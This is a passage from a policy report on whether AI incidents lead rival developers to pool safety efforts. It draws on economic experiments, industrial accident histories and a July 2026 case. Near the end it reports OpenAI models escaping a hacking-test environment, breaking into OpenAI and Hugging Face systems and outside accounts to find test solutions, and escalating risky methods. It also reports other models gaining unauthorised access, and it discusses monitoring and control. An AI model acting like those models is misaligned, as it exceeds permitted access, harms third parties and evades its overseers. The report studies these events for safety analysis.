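| One always Unsafe: the Unsafe player | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| One always Unsafe: the Safe player | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Real players: share of Unsafe choices from round 2 on | 64.0% | 55.8% | 56.4% |

Fernández Domingos and Han had registered a prediction that players would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but they were not. Players' attitudes to risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, did not predict how they played either. The researchers added the 10% condition after seeing these results, and players in it chose Unsafe more often than players in either of the other two (p = 0.049 for each comparison). This finding is less reliable than the planned comparison, partly because the later recruits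 were a different mix of people. South Africans made up 67 of the 97 players at 10%, but only 82 of the 241 at the two higher levels.

The prize may explain why the higher risks deterred so few people. A lead of half a step is enough to win it, so a player whose rival always chooses Safe needs to choose Unsafe only once. At a maximum risk of 90%, one Unsafe choice in nine rounds carries a 10% chance of a setback and gives expected earnings of about 99, compared with 59 for choosing Safe every round.

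After neither of their planned tests found an effect, Fernández Domingos and Han ran an exploratory analysis of how each choice depended on the previous round, using 2,888 decisions by 338 people. Players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so, with odds about 1.8 times as high (coefficient = 0.607). In the type of model the researchers had originally planned to use, the odds were only about 1.3 times as high, and the effect was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.057).

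The evidence for the finding in the paper's title is weaker. Players who were behind chose Unsafe more often, but the effect is significant in only one version of the analysis (p = 0.048), and the simplest versions show a slight effect in the opposite direction. The coefficients also imply that falling behind affected only players who had just chosen Safe. All these results are correlations, since each choice depends on everything both players have done before it.

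The experiment has clear limits as a guide to AI incidents. Nothing went wrong until the race was over, so nobody had to respond to an event. The setback hurt only the player who suffered it, whereas an AI disaster could hurt every developer. Players also had no shared pot, so the results concern individual restraint, not pooled money. The results suggest that a warning may do little to slow a race if it only raises developers' estimate of a risk they already consider serious. News that a rival is cutting corners could make matters worse.

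### Rivals who share a pot

Rivalry can reduce contributions sharply even when nothing threatens the group. In Andreoni's *Cooperation in Public-Goods Experiments* (1995), students played ten rounds in groups of five, with new groups each round and a marginal per capita return of 0.5. Students in the ordinary game gave 44% of their endowments. Others were paid the same way but also learned how their earnings ranked within the group, and they gave 23%. When pay depended on rank, from 95 cents a round for first place to 65 cents for last, contributions averaged 13%.

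The drop from 44% to 23% is the more relevant one for AI developers. Paying by rank removes every gain from cooperation because players then divide a fixed sum, whereas developers can all gain from avoiding a disaster. But developers do see where they rank, for example on public benchmarks. Rivalry may not explain the whole drop, because, as Andreoni points out, information about rank could also have helped confused players see that free riding earned more money.

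Barclay and Benard (2013), in *Who Cries Wolf, and When?*, put rivals under a common threat. Groups of three played 20 rounds in which one member, the leader, received 80 lab dollars a round and the others received 50. Each dollar put in the pot returned 50 cents to every member and lowered the group's chance of failing by half a percentage point. If the group failed, everyone lost their earnings from that round and the one before. The computer drew a new threat level between 0% and 100% every round.

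In one version, chance decided when the leader lost the position. In the other, players competed for it by keeping money, and the two lower members could unseat the leader if they kept more between them. The same 96 people played both versions. When they competed, they gave 38% of their endowments, compared with 50% when chance decided, and their groups failed in 24% of rounds, compared with 15%.

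Competing players still contributed more when they perceived a greater threat. In another of Barclay and Benard's studies, 66 people always competed for the position, and each extra percentage point of perceived threat raised contributions by about 0.31% of the endowment. At that rate, perceived threat would have to rise by nearly 40 points to offset the 12 points lost to rivalry.

At least two things could explain the contrast with the AI race. A failure hit leaders and followers alike, so winning offered no protection. Each player also saw the threat change from round to round, which makes a response easier to detect than when different people face different risks.

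Actual losses had less effect than perceived danger. In both of these studies, a group failure made no difference to contributions in the next round. Barclay and Benard later ran the game with 120 people playing business co-owners who competed to be "sales leader" (*The effects of social vs. asocial threats on group cooperation*, 2020). When the threat was a weak economy, players gave about 7 percentage points more after a failure, but the researchers had not planned this test. As with the coin flips in Senegal, players learned nothing about later danger from a failure, so these studies do not test the main reason an AI incident might change behaviour.

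The players also had to rely on an announced threat level, which any of them could pay to raise or lower. In the 2013 study with 66 people, leaders spent about 2 dollars a round to make the threat look worse, more than four times as much as the others. This drew roughly 3 extra dollars a round from the other two members combined. Leaders spent more on exaggeration when others could compete for their position. A leading developer that warns of danger after an incident may be suspected of exaggerating for the same reason, but the players kept responding to the announcements even though they knew someone might have inflated them.

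### Competition in a climate game

Mokos, Vásárhelyi and colleagues (2024) added competition to the collective-risk game in *The Role of Competition, Earned Money and Personal Characteristics in Climate Games*. In Hungary, 288 people played in groups of six. Each player started with 3,000 units (about €8), and each group needed to collect 9,000 over ten rounds. In the ordinary version, everyone in a group that fell short lost half of their remaining money. In the competitive version, the two players with the most money kept 90% of it, the middle two 50% and the poorest two 10%. Half of the groups had to earn their starting money by counting zeros in a grid.

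| Groups that reached the target | No competition | Competition |
|---|---|---|
| Money given to players | 8 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
| Money earned by players | 10 of 12 | 8 of 12 |

Overall, 75% of groups succeeded without competition and 50% with it, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.135). The experiment had 24 groups per condition and would have needed about 60 to have a good chance of detecting a true difference of that size.

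The competitive version also reduced the losses from failure for a group that gave nothing. Tied players all received the higher percentage, so if nobody contributed, each player kept 2,700 units, compared with 1,500 if everyone paid a fair share and the group succeeded. Competition may therefore have lowered contributions by making failure less harmful than a real catastrophe would be. However, the experimenters did not draw attention to the rule about ties, so players may not have noticed it. Only 6 of the 144 competing players gave nothing, the same number as without competition.

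Groups playing with money they had earned gave more than groups playing with money they had been given, 8,188 units on average against 7,625 (p = 0.03), though Mokos and colleagues had expected them to give less. Most laboratory games use money given to the players, so critics could object that developers would be less generous with their own. This result does not support that objection, at least for small sums.

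### Rivalry between teams

Competition between groups has the opposite effect, increasing cooperation within each group. In *Between-group competition and human cooperation* (Puurtinen and Mappes, 2008), 192 students played in groups of four. Each student had 20 units a round, and each unit contributed returned half a unit to every member of the group. In one version, the experimenters also paired the groups, and the poorer group paid the richer one twice the difference between their totals. Students earned an average of 333 units over ten rounds with this competition and 251 without it, which implies that they contributed about 13 units a round instead of about 5.

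Most of this effect could be a response to incentives. In the ordinary game, a player lost half of each unit they gave, while in the competitive version the gain against the other group exactly covered that loss. *Between-group competition, intra-group cooperation and relative performance* describes five experiments with different rules, and contributions were also higher under competition between groups in all five. In *Group-Level Selection Increases Cooperation in the Public Goods Game*, Eckel, Fatas and colleagues (2016) obtained very high contributions by removing the lowest-earning groups from the game.

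A rival may not be necessary for this effect. Barclay and Benard describe an experiment by Jordan and colleagues in which people gave more when their group had to reach a threshold, whether or not they were competing with another group. Majolo and Romero (2018) discuss that finding in their commentary, *No unique effect of intergroup competition on cooperation*. In Barclay and Benard's own business game, however, players gave about 7 percentage points more when the threat to their firm was described as a rival business than when it was described as a weak economy, although the payoffs were identical.

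An incident that developers blame on foreign competitors or outside attackers might therefore increase cooperation among them more than one they blame on the technology. That would help safety only if they pooled resources for safety, and developers who unite to beat a foreign rival have just as much reason to pool resources to build AI faster.

### Role-play and language-model players

Exercises in which people act out an AI race allow more realistic bargaining than these games. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports that cooperation was difficult and that racing led technology firms to ignore or minimise safety efforts. Such exercises can suggest how a race might unfold, but without a comparison group they cannot isolate the effect of an incident.

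Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, ran Fernández Domingos and Han's race with seven language models in place of the human players. Over the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe choices ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, compared with 56% for people. Claude Opus 5 responded to risk much more strongly than people did, choosing Unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest.

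These choices depended heavily on the prompt. When Pham and colleagues told models to play a risk-loving executive instead of a very cautious one, the share of Unsafe choices rose by 50 to 98 percentage points. When they tested whether a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, could follow the game, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22%.

Sreedhar, Cai and colleagues (2025) found in *Simulating Cooperative Prosocial Behavior with Multi-Agent LLMs* that GPT-4o mini agents playing ordinary public-goods games reproduced the direction of several effects seen in people but often exaggerated their size. The size of the response to an AI incident matters as much as its direction, because a small or brief response would change little. Companies also decide under pressure from investors, customers and courts, which a model playing a company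 in a short game does not face.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies combines competing players, a shared safety pot and an incident that affects one player partway through the game. Barclay and Benard's study comes closest, but the failures in it affected the whole group and gave players no information about later danger.

A suitable experiment could have groups of four race for a prize over an uncertain number of rounds. In each round, players would divide 20 tokens among speed, safeguards for their own company and a shared safety pot. At the end, a disaster might wipe out everyone's earnings, and each token in the shared pot would make this less likely. The starting probability of disaster would be 20% in half of the races and 80% in the rest, and players would not know which applied to their race.

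In some races, an incident midway through would cost a randomly chosen player half of their earnings. Incidents would have to be more common in the dangerous races to serve as a warning. If they happened in 75% of the dangerous races and 25% of the others, a player who learned of an incident should raise their estimate of the chance of disaster from 50% to 65%, before accounting for the effect of the pot.

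The experimenters would vary who hears about the incident. They would announce it to everyone in some groups and tell only the victim in others. In a third set, they would tell each player privately, without revealing that the others had been told too. This would separate the effect of fearing the danger from the effect of being confident that others will act. Other groups would suffer an equal loss that they knew was unrelated to the danger, or no loss at all. Half of the groups in each condition would play without a prize for winning.

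| Result | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Shared contributions rise after a public announcement, but not when players hear separately | Players give more because they expect others to respond to the same news |
| Only the victim gives more, even after a public announcement | Suffering an incident changes behaviour, but hearing about one does not |
| Spending rises on players' own safeguards but not on the shared pot | The incident leads to self-protection, not cooperation |
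| Rivals spend more on speed after a public announcement | They treat the victim's loss as a chance to pull ahead |
| Shared contributions rise only in groups without a prize | Rivalry blocks a response that would otherwise occur |
| An unrelated loss has the same effect as an incident | Players are reacting to the loss itself, not to what it reveals about the danger |

The race would have to continue for many rounds after the incident, because a first reaction may fade, as it did after the narrow warning in the Australian game.

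## What rival firms in other industries did after accidents

Nobody has run that experiment, but several industries have faced a similar situation. One company had an accident, its rivals learned of it at once, and they had to decide whether to pay for safety together. But governments usually reacted at the same time, so the cause of any change is harder to identify than in a laboratory.

The table compares how American companies responded to four accidents.

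| Accident | Time to a joint response | What companies pooled | Who enforced it | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 (nuclear power) | 9 months | Dues, inspectors and operating experience | Other chief executives, a mutual insurer and the federal regulator | Fewer emergency shutdowns, but no non-members to compare with |
| Bhopal, 1984 (chemicals) | Nearly 5 years | Codes of practice and advice | Nobody outside the trade association | Members improved no faster than non-members |
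| *Exxon Valdez*, 1989 (oil transport) | 17 months | Over $900 million in five years for spill response | Federal rules that proved weaker than expected | Clean-up service continued, but joint research stopped |
| Deepwater Horizon, 2010 (offshore drilling) | 3 months to a pledge, 10 to a working system | $1 billion for equipment to contain a blowout | The regulator that issued drilling permits | A new capability, with an unknown effect on overall risk |

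### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

The accident at Three Mile Island on 28 March 1979 melted part of a reactor core but released very little radiation. The reaction to it still kept the American nuclear industry from expanding for more than three decades, according to *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter in which the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling (2011) looks for models the oil industry could copy. A presidential commission on the nuclear accident told the utilities to set and police their own standards of excellence. In December 1979, two months after that recommendation, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a nonprofit that inspects their plants.

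INPO pools money and people from its member utilities. In 2010 it had about 400 employees and a budget of $99 million, and each utility contributed according to the number of reactors it owned. A team of about 20 inspects every site every two years. Roughly a third of the team are permanent inspectors, a third are on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest come from other utilities for that inspection alone. INPO then shares useful lessons with all its members without naming the plant.

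Rees (1994), in *Hostages of Each Other*, gives the best-known explanation. Before the accident, each utility had behaved like an "island unto itself". Afterwards, the utilities joined forces against what Rees calls "a mutual internal threat, unsafe nuclear utilities". An accident at the worst-run plant could turn the public and the government against the best-run one, so a careful utility had a selfish reason to help a careless one. Unlike the players in Tan's race model, the utilities could also make another company's plant safer.

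Despite this common interest, a utility could still neglect its own plant and rely on the others to be careful. INPO discourages that partly through embarrassment. Each year its president meets privately with the heads of the 26 utilities and reveals every site's grade, from 1 (best) to 5. The head of a utility with a 4 has to explain it on the spot. The utilities' mutual insurer also sees the grades and charges lower premiums for well-graded sites. A utility that left INPO would have to show the insurer that it had equivalent oversight, and none has left.

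The federal regulator can also close a plant. In December 1984, INPO's inspectors began reporting serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, including workers asleep on the job. The utility's response did not satisfy INPO, and the regulator eventually ordered a shutdown. An industry panel convened by INPO then condemned the utility's recovery plan, and several top executives lost their jobs. *Changing Business as Usual* treats this episode, which ended in 1988, nine years after the accident, as the moment when INPO gained real authority. INPO needed the regulator's help to gain it.

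The utilities also had less to lose from sharing than most companies do. Most sold electricity in their own territories at regulated prices, so a utility that taught another to run a reactor safely did not lose customers to it. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) mentions this weak competition as one reason for INPO's success, along with the small number of companies and the regulator's power to punish.

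According to the commission's figures, the industry has greatly reduced emergency shutdowns and cut radiation accident rates to a sixth of their level in the 1980s. INPO probably contributed to the improvement, but nobody knows how much, because every operator belongs to it, which leaves no outsiders for comparison, and because the regulator also tightened its rules after the accident. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has questioned the rigour of some inspections and the impartiality of an industry-funded body.

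### Chemicals after Bhopal

In December 1984, a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The Canadian chemical industry launched a safety and environmental programme called Responsible Care the next year. The main American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted it in October 1989, after years of falling public trust. The share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another.

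Chemical companies therefore depended on each other's safety too. An accident at one company lowered the share prices of others with related operations, according to *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business*, a Tuck School of Business article on research by King and others.

Every member of the association had to adopt Responsible Care, which set out more than 100 management practices but did not specify what results companies should achieve. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without saying how much. King and Lenox remark that a company could comply by using less office paper. Companies assessed their own progress, with no outside review required, and the association had expelled no members for falling short.

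King and Lenox tested the programme with federal data on toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996, covering 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with the amount expected for its size and line of business. Neither version of their test found that membership sped up improvement. In the first, members (130 in 1990 and 160 by 1996) became cleaner more slowly than non-members. The second controlled for fixed differences between companies and found no statistically significant difference, but it is weak because it relies on the few companies that joined or left after 1990.

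Toxicity-weighted emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period. Improvement sped up after 1990, but only among non-members, perhaps because public attention shifted to companies outside Responsible Care. King and Lenox warn that members may have reported their emissions more fully than others, which would make members look dirtier at the start. The study measured routine emissions rather than accidents, so it cannot show whether the programme made another Bhopal less likely.

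Free riding can undermine a voluntary programme like this. Suppose real improvements cost a company 10 and, by improving the industry's reputation, return 1 to every company in it, including itself. A member that only fills in the forms saves a net 9 and still benefits from the programme's good name. If the penalty for cheating were 20, cheating would stop paying once the chance of punishment rose above 45%. With self-assessment and no expulsions, that chance was close to zero. Economists call this problem moral hazard. They also expect adverse selection, meaning companies with the most to hide have the most to gain from joining. King and Lenox also found signs of this, since companies that polluted more than similar ones were more likely to be members.

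*Changing Business as Usual* is more favorable to Responsible Care, citing an analysis that attributes its success to executives who press lagging companies at industry meetings. Both accounts could be right if peer pressure got companies to adopt the codes without making their plants much cleaner.

The programme did help companies financially. After it began, an accident at one company lowered the others' share prices much less. So Responsible Care seems to have partly protected companies from the effects of each other's accidents without improving their performance. This was bad for safety because it removed some of the pressure to cooperate. A set of principles that AI developers signed after an incident could similarly calm investors and legislators before anyone had done the safety work.

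### Oil companies after the *Exxon Valdez*

In March 1989, the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil. In August 1990, 20 oil companies set up the Marine Spill Response Corporation (MSRC), a nonprofit with ships and equipment for cleaning up large spills. *Best Effort Response To Cleaning Up Oil Spills*, by Costello, MSRC's president at the time, describes a five-year programme costing $800 million. A history of MSRC published by the Nippon Foundation puts the final cost at more than $900 million.

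MSRC also had $30–35 million for five years of research into better clean-up methods. The research stopped when the five years ended. *Response/Clean-Up Technology Research & Development and the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill*, a paper by the oil spill commission's staff, reports that MSRC had no research budget in 2010. The companies had not replaced it with much research of their own. ExxonMobil, for instance, estimated that it had spent about $60 million on containment and clean-up technology over 20 years, compared with $1.05 billion on all research and development in 2009.

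Sources give different reasons why the research stopped. The American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main lobbying group, says the research had met its objectives. *Changing Business as Usual* attributes the end to fading memories of the spill. The Nippon Foundation's history says the Coast Guard's new rules were less strict than the industry had expected, and that some of the companies that paid for MSRC "no longer felt a strict obligation under the law" to maintain it. Memories of the spill and legal pressure weakened in the same years, so this case can't separate their effects.

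The rest of the programme lasted better. From 2000 to 2008, companies still paid MSRC about $70–75 million a year. The commission's staff stress that the value of its equipment fell from about $325 million in 1990 to $113 million in 2008. Part of this fall may be ordinary accounting depreciation, since MSRC says it did not reduce its equipment when it restructured in 1996. But in 2010 the equipment was too old and too limited for the much larger Deepwater Horizon spill.

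Only the part that gave each company a private benefit survived. The law requires tanker owners and others to have clean-up resources available, and a company could meet that requirement by joining MSRC. Better clean-up methods would have helped every oil company, including those that had not paid for the research.

### Oil companies after Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out, destroying the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, killing 11 people and spilling about 5 million barrels of oil. Engineers capped the well on 15 July. Six days later, Chevron, ConocoPhillips, ExxonMobil and Shell announced that they would put an initial $1 billion into a joint system for containing future blowouts (ConocoPhillips, *New Oil Spill Containment System to Protect Gulf of Mexico*, 2010). Each paid $250 million. This is the closest of these cases to AI developers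 jointly funding a safety project, because the four companies compete directly.

Rival oil companies founded the Marine Well Containment Company in December 2010 and had an interim containment system ready less than three months later, on 17 February 2011, according to a timeline in *Marine Well Containment Company* (Massey, 2011). By the end of March the company had ten members, each with an equal share and an equal vote. Massey, its chief executive, told Congress in *Testimony on "Gulf of Mexico"* (2011) that these members had drilled about 70% of the Gulf's deepwater wells from 2007 to 2009. Other operators could pay to use the system for a particular well.

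The companies had a strong private reason to hurry. The government had suspended deepwater drilling, and The Maritime Executive's *Major Oil Companies Join Together to Create "Marine Well Containment Company"* (2011) links their plan to efforts to get the ban lifted. A notice from the regulator, BOEMRE, effective 8 November 2010, also required operators to give information about their resources for containing a blowout. The Interior Department said BOEMRE would check whether each deepwater operator had access to containment equipment and could deploy it. When the first new deepwater permit was issued, BOEMRE's director said the operator had shown it could contain a subsea blowout, Marine Link reported.

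Paying for the system therefore helped a company get back to drilling. In terms of the public-goods game, the government had raised the private return from contributing. It had also made free riding difficult, since a company without access to containment equipment could not expect a permit. Sharing the equipment did not change the companies' competitive positions, because it doesn't help anyone find oil.

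Smaller companies could still have waited for the large ones to build the system, but the large companies built it anyway because they stood to gain more from drilling again than it cost. King and Lenox trace the general idea to the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a few members of a small group may value a shared good enough to contribute more than their share toward it. A leading AI developer might do the same if an incident had closed its market.

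The system was designed for another Macondo and could not have handled a blowout like the one at the Ixtoc well in 1979, when the rig collapsed on top of the well. *Changing Business as Usual* warned that the company might become underfunded and stop innovating, as MSRC had. That does not seem to have happened. The National Academies (2023), which advise the US government on science, found in *Advancing Understanding of Offshore Oil and Gas Systemic Risk* that the industry had invested billions of dollars in well-capping capabilities.

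Cooperation on preventing accidents was weaker. The commission had wanted an independent safety institute like INPO, but the industry set up its Center for Offshore Safety within the American Petroleum Institute and made membership voluntary. The center's members account for about 60% of offshore production, according to *Changes in Offshore Safety Since 2010*, a chapter of the National Academies' report. The Academies found no visible, industry-wide commitment to a culture that supports safety. They judged that most of the industry was managing its risks considerably better than in 2010, but lacked the data to tell whether the risk of a catastrophe had fallen.

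Oil companies were also slow to share data on incidents. A reporting system funded by the regulator took more than a decade to begin publishing consistent figures, partly because companies feared legal liability. Airlines have done better. Although they compete for passengers, virtually all American carriers pool sensitive safety data, and the aviation regulator has promised not to use the data to punish them. Competing companies can therefore share information if the law protects those that do.

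### How far to trust these cases

Well-known cases such as INPO and the containment company make cooperation after accidents look more common than it is, because an accident that leads to no joint response leaves no organisation to study.

The oil industry shows how large this bias could be. Companies reported 79 losses of well control in the Gulf of Mexico between 1996 and 2009, but they did not build a joint system for capping deepwater wells until after Macondo. One warning came in August 2009, eight months before Macondo, when a well at the Montara field off Australia blew out and leaked for two and a half months. The cement seal had failed, and Halliburton, the contractor responsible for it, later cemented the Macondo well too. Most of the 79 incidents were much smaller than Macondo, but most AI incidents are too.

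Companies can also learn a lesson and apply it only where they have to. In 1988, an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. Britain then required operators to present a "safety case", a document showing how they control the hazards of each installation. In the United States, the American Petroleum Institute resisted a mandatory safety management system for years, and the government did not impose one until after Macondo. From 2004 to 2009, the death rate per hour worked offshore was more than four times as high in American waters as in European ones. Ignorance cannot explain that gap, since many companies in the Gulf already used safety management systems in the North Sea, though other differences between the two regions could explain part of it.

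Even the company that has the accident may not change much. BP promised to learn from three dangerous failures at its Grangemouth complex in Scotland in 2000. In 2005, an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people, and an independent panel concluded that BP had missed the chance to make lasting changes after Grangemouth. But Exxon introduced a strict safety management system three years after the *Exxon Valdez* spill and reported impressive results. How much a company changes after its own accident therefore depends heavily on its management.

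The threat of regulation makes every successful case harder to interpret. According to Nash, who studied environmental codes in American trade associations, such codes have emerged only in industries that the public and the government consider unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control. Companies in those industries have reason to expect stricter rules, so we rarely see how they would respond to an accident without that threat. Support for MSRC weakened when the rules turned out to be mild, which hints that cooperation depends partly on the threat.

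Of the four responses in the table, only Responsible Care had a large group of non-members to compare with, and it showed no benefit. The others might look less successful with a similar comparison.

### Conditions that recur

Agreements between governments suggest further conditions for cooperation after an accident. The Chernobyl accident of April 1986 led to two binding treaties within five months, one on early notification of nuclear accidents and one on assistance. Its fallout had crossed borders, its source was beyond dispute, and the International Atomic Energy Agency already had the experts and the standing to draft a treaty. Three Mile Island, where the harm stayed within one country, led to no treaty. The Fukushima accident of 2011 had the same severity rating as Chernobyl but led only to a non-binding action plan.

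The harm an event does is a poor guide to how countries respond. Countries agreed to phase down ozone-destroying chemicals in 1987, two years after scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, but negotiations were already under way and the largest manufacturer expected to profit from substitutes. COVID-19 did far more harm than any of these events, yet countries took more than three years to negotiate a pandemic treaty, and the United States did not join.

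The table sets out the conditions that recur, with a judgement on whether each holds for AI developers.

| Condition | Where it mattered | Does it hold for AI developers? |
|---|---|---|
| An accident at one company hurts the others | Nuclear power, chemicals, offshore drilling | Partly. New rules or public anger could hurt them all, but rivals may also win the company's customers. |
| An outsider can penalise companies that do not take part | Present in nuclear power and offshore drilling, missing in chemicals | Mostly not. Developers need no licence comparable to a reactor licence or a drilling permit. |
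| A few companies can pay for most of the work | Nuclear power, both oil cases | Yes, among the leading developers. |
| Sharing does not help a rival get ahead | Nuclear power, well containment | For some work, such as sharing information about attackers, but not for methods that also make models more useful. |
| The cause is clear and a remedy is available | Well containment, the ozone treaty | For many security flaws, yes. For controlling much more capable models, no. |
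| Someone other than the company checks its performance | Present in nuclear power, missing in early Responsible Care | Partly. Outsiders test some models, but developers control most of the evidence. |

The lack of an outside penalty is probably the most serious gap. This condition separates INPO from early Responsible Care more clearly than any other, and it would matter for the planned AI standards body too. AI developers would also find it harder to adopt INPO's model than utilities did. Oil & Gas Journal's *The Spill Report* notes that oil companies worry more than regulated utilities about antitrust law and exposing proprietary information, and AI developers share both concerns.

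Developers are therefore more likely to pool some kinds of safety work than others. A joint team that helps any developer contain a stolen or runaway model would resemble the oil companies' capping equipment. It would have a definite purpose and give no developer a lead, and a regulator or insurer could require it. Long-term research into controlling future models is closer to MSRC's abandoned research programme. It would help companies that had not paid for it, and its funding would be at risk once memories of the incident had faded.

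## What AI developers did after the July 2026 incident

The American companies in those four cases took between three months and several years to respond together. AI developers have had less than five months since the July 2026 incident. In that incident, OpenAI models got out of the environment where the company was testing their hacking ability. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and Hugging Face's to look for solutions to the test, and they also got into four accounts on other online services.

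OpenAI (2026) called the event an "unprecedented cyber incident" when it disclosed its role on 21 July. Five weeks later, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) used the term "warning shot".

The table lists the main steps developers took or proposed from mid-July to early December, and the level of cooperation each has reached so far. A pause by a single company counts as that company's own safety spending, because the delay costs it money but no rival has agreed to match the pause.

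| Date (2026) | Step | Level reached | Link to the July incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 July | Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, proposes a standards body funded by developers | Public statement | None: nobody had disclosed the incident yet |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces strict controls on its research systems | Own safety spending | Direct |
| 27 July | Nvidia and 36 other organisations launch a security alliance | Shared information | Nvidia cites the incident |
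| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some training | Own safety spending | One of two stated causes |
| 26 August | OpenAI and two outside research groups publish reports | Shared information | Direct |
| 12 September | Dario Amodei calls for slower development, and rivals agree | Public statement | Uncertain |
| 15 September | OpenAI confirms safety talks with Anthropic and Google | Shared information at most | Plausible |
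| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI pauses work on its most capable models | Own safety spending | Response to a later incident |
| 24 September | News breaks of a planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Pooled money, if it opens | Builds on the 14 July proposal |
| Late September | Six companies sign a White House accord | Public statement, with spending to follow | Uncertain |
| 9 November | Ten companies sign the Paris Call | Public statement | Uncertain |
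| 30 November | Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI propose common limits | Public statement | Uncertain |
| 4 December | Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replies with comparable figures | Shared information | Uncertain |

### What OpenAI changed on its own

OpenAI first deactivated and encrypted the research model that had done most of the damage, and stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It then decided case by case which work could resume.

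On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had taken the larger step of stopping reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trying tasks and receiving rewards. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that this was the first time OpenAI had paused any part of its development over safety concerns.

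The new monitoring will probably cost OpenAI more in the long run than the investigation did. The company already had automated systems that monitored models' actions and reasoning, but had not applied them to the tests that led to the break-in. It now requires them whenever models at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the cost of the computing it covers, though this varies a lot. At that rate, monitoring $100 million of computing would cost another $20 million. By comparison, experts told Fortune that the computing needed to investigate the incident had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million.

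Most of this spending benefits OpenAI first, since the models had compromised its own research systems, and a purely selfish company would have done much the same. Outsiders benefit too, because the next victim might have been another outside company, as Hugging Face was. OpenAI did not make any of these measures conditional on what its rivals did.

The training pause had a second cause. On 7 August, OpenAI determined that Astra, an unreleased model that had played no part in the break-in, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its internal safety rules. According to Forlini, those rules already committed the company to pausing development at that level, so it might have paused without the incident. In August, OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but in September it said it had paused training after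 the incident. The controls it announced on 21 July are easier to attribute to the incident because they came before the finding about Astra.

A smaller incident in September gives better evidence that OpenAI had changed. OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that after a research model gained limited internet access, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. In early July, by contrast, when it found a security problem in the systems that its models later used to get out, it repaired them and restarted its tests within days. The company seems to have become more willing to stop work, at least while the public was watching.

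Anthropic heard the same news in July but did not pause. On 14 August it said that its most capable models did not require a pause as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). Its models had also gained unauthorised access to other systems during testing, after accidentally receiving internet access. In February, Anthropic had withdrawn a commitment to pause training if its models became too capable to control (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

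OpenAI, which had the most serious incident, stopped some work, while Anthropic, its closest rival, carried on. Developers may respond much more to their own incidents than to other companies' incidents. But OpenAI also had Astra to deal with, and Anthropic may already have had better safeguards, as it says. Two companies are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

### Shared information and outside scrutiny

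OpenAI's clearest contribution to a public good was publishing a 37-page technical report on what had gone wrong. METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control them, published a separate 91-page analysis on the same day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Other developers can use both documents to look for the same weaknesses in their own tests. Some of these weaknesses may be common. For example, OpenAI found that its models rarely gave up on tasks that appeared impossible and tried increasingly risky methods instead.

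METR and Redwood did the outside analysis at OpenAI's request. It covered only 7 to 13 July, although the models had first evaded their restrictions in May. It still went further than an internal review because outsiders wrote and published their own findings.

The largest new group, the Open Secure AI Alliance, formed without the company responsible for the incident. Nvidia launched it on 27 July to build and share open-source security tools. Raj points out in *Nvidia forms 37-member AI safety alliance with Microsoft, SpaceX, Palantir* that its 37 founding members include Microsoft, SpaceX and Hugging Face, but not OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Nvidia presented the alliance as applying a lesson from the break-in. Safety restrictions on leading American models had hindered Hugging Face's investigation, so its staff used GLM 5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download and run, to analyse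 more than 17,000 of the attackers' actions.

The alliance also served its members' business interests. American lawmakers were considering limits on Chinese AI systems, many of which are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them. The week before, more than twenty companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Palantir, had signed a letter against "premature restrictions" on open-weight models, according to Mint's *Nvidia, Microsoft, SpaceX, Palantir launch AI safety pact*. Their case would be stronger if the alliance showed such models defending a company against attack. The shared tools could still benefit everyone, including developers outside the alliance, and the members' self-interest may help keep the tools going, as it did for the oil companies' clean-up service.

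In September, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give independent evaluators more access to their work. In an essay of 12 September, Amodei proposed that developers give evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for other developers, and Altman said that OpenAI would do the same, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

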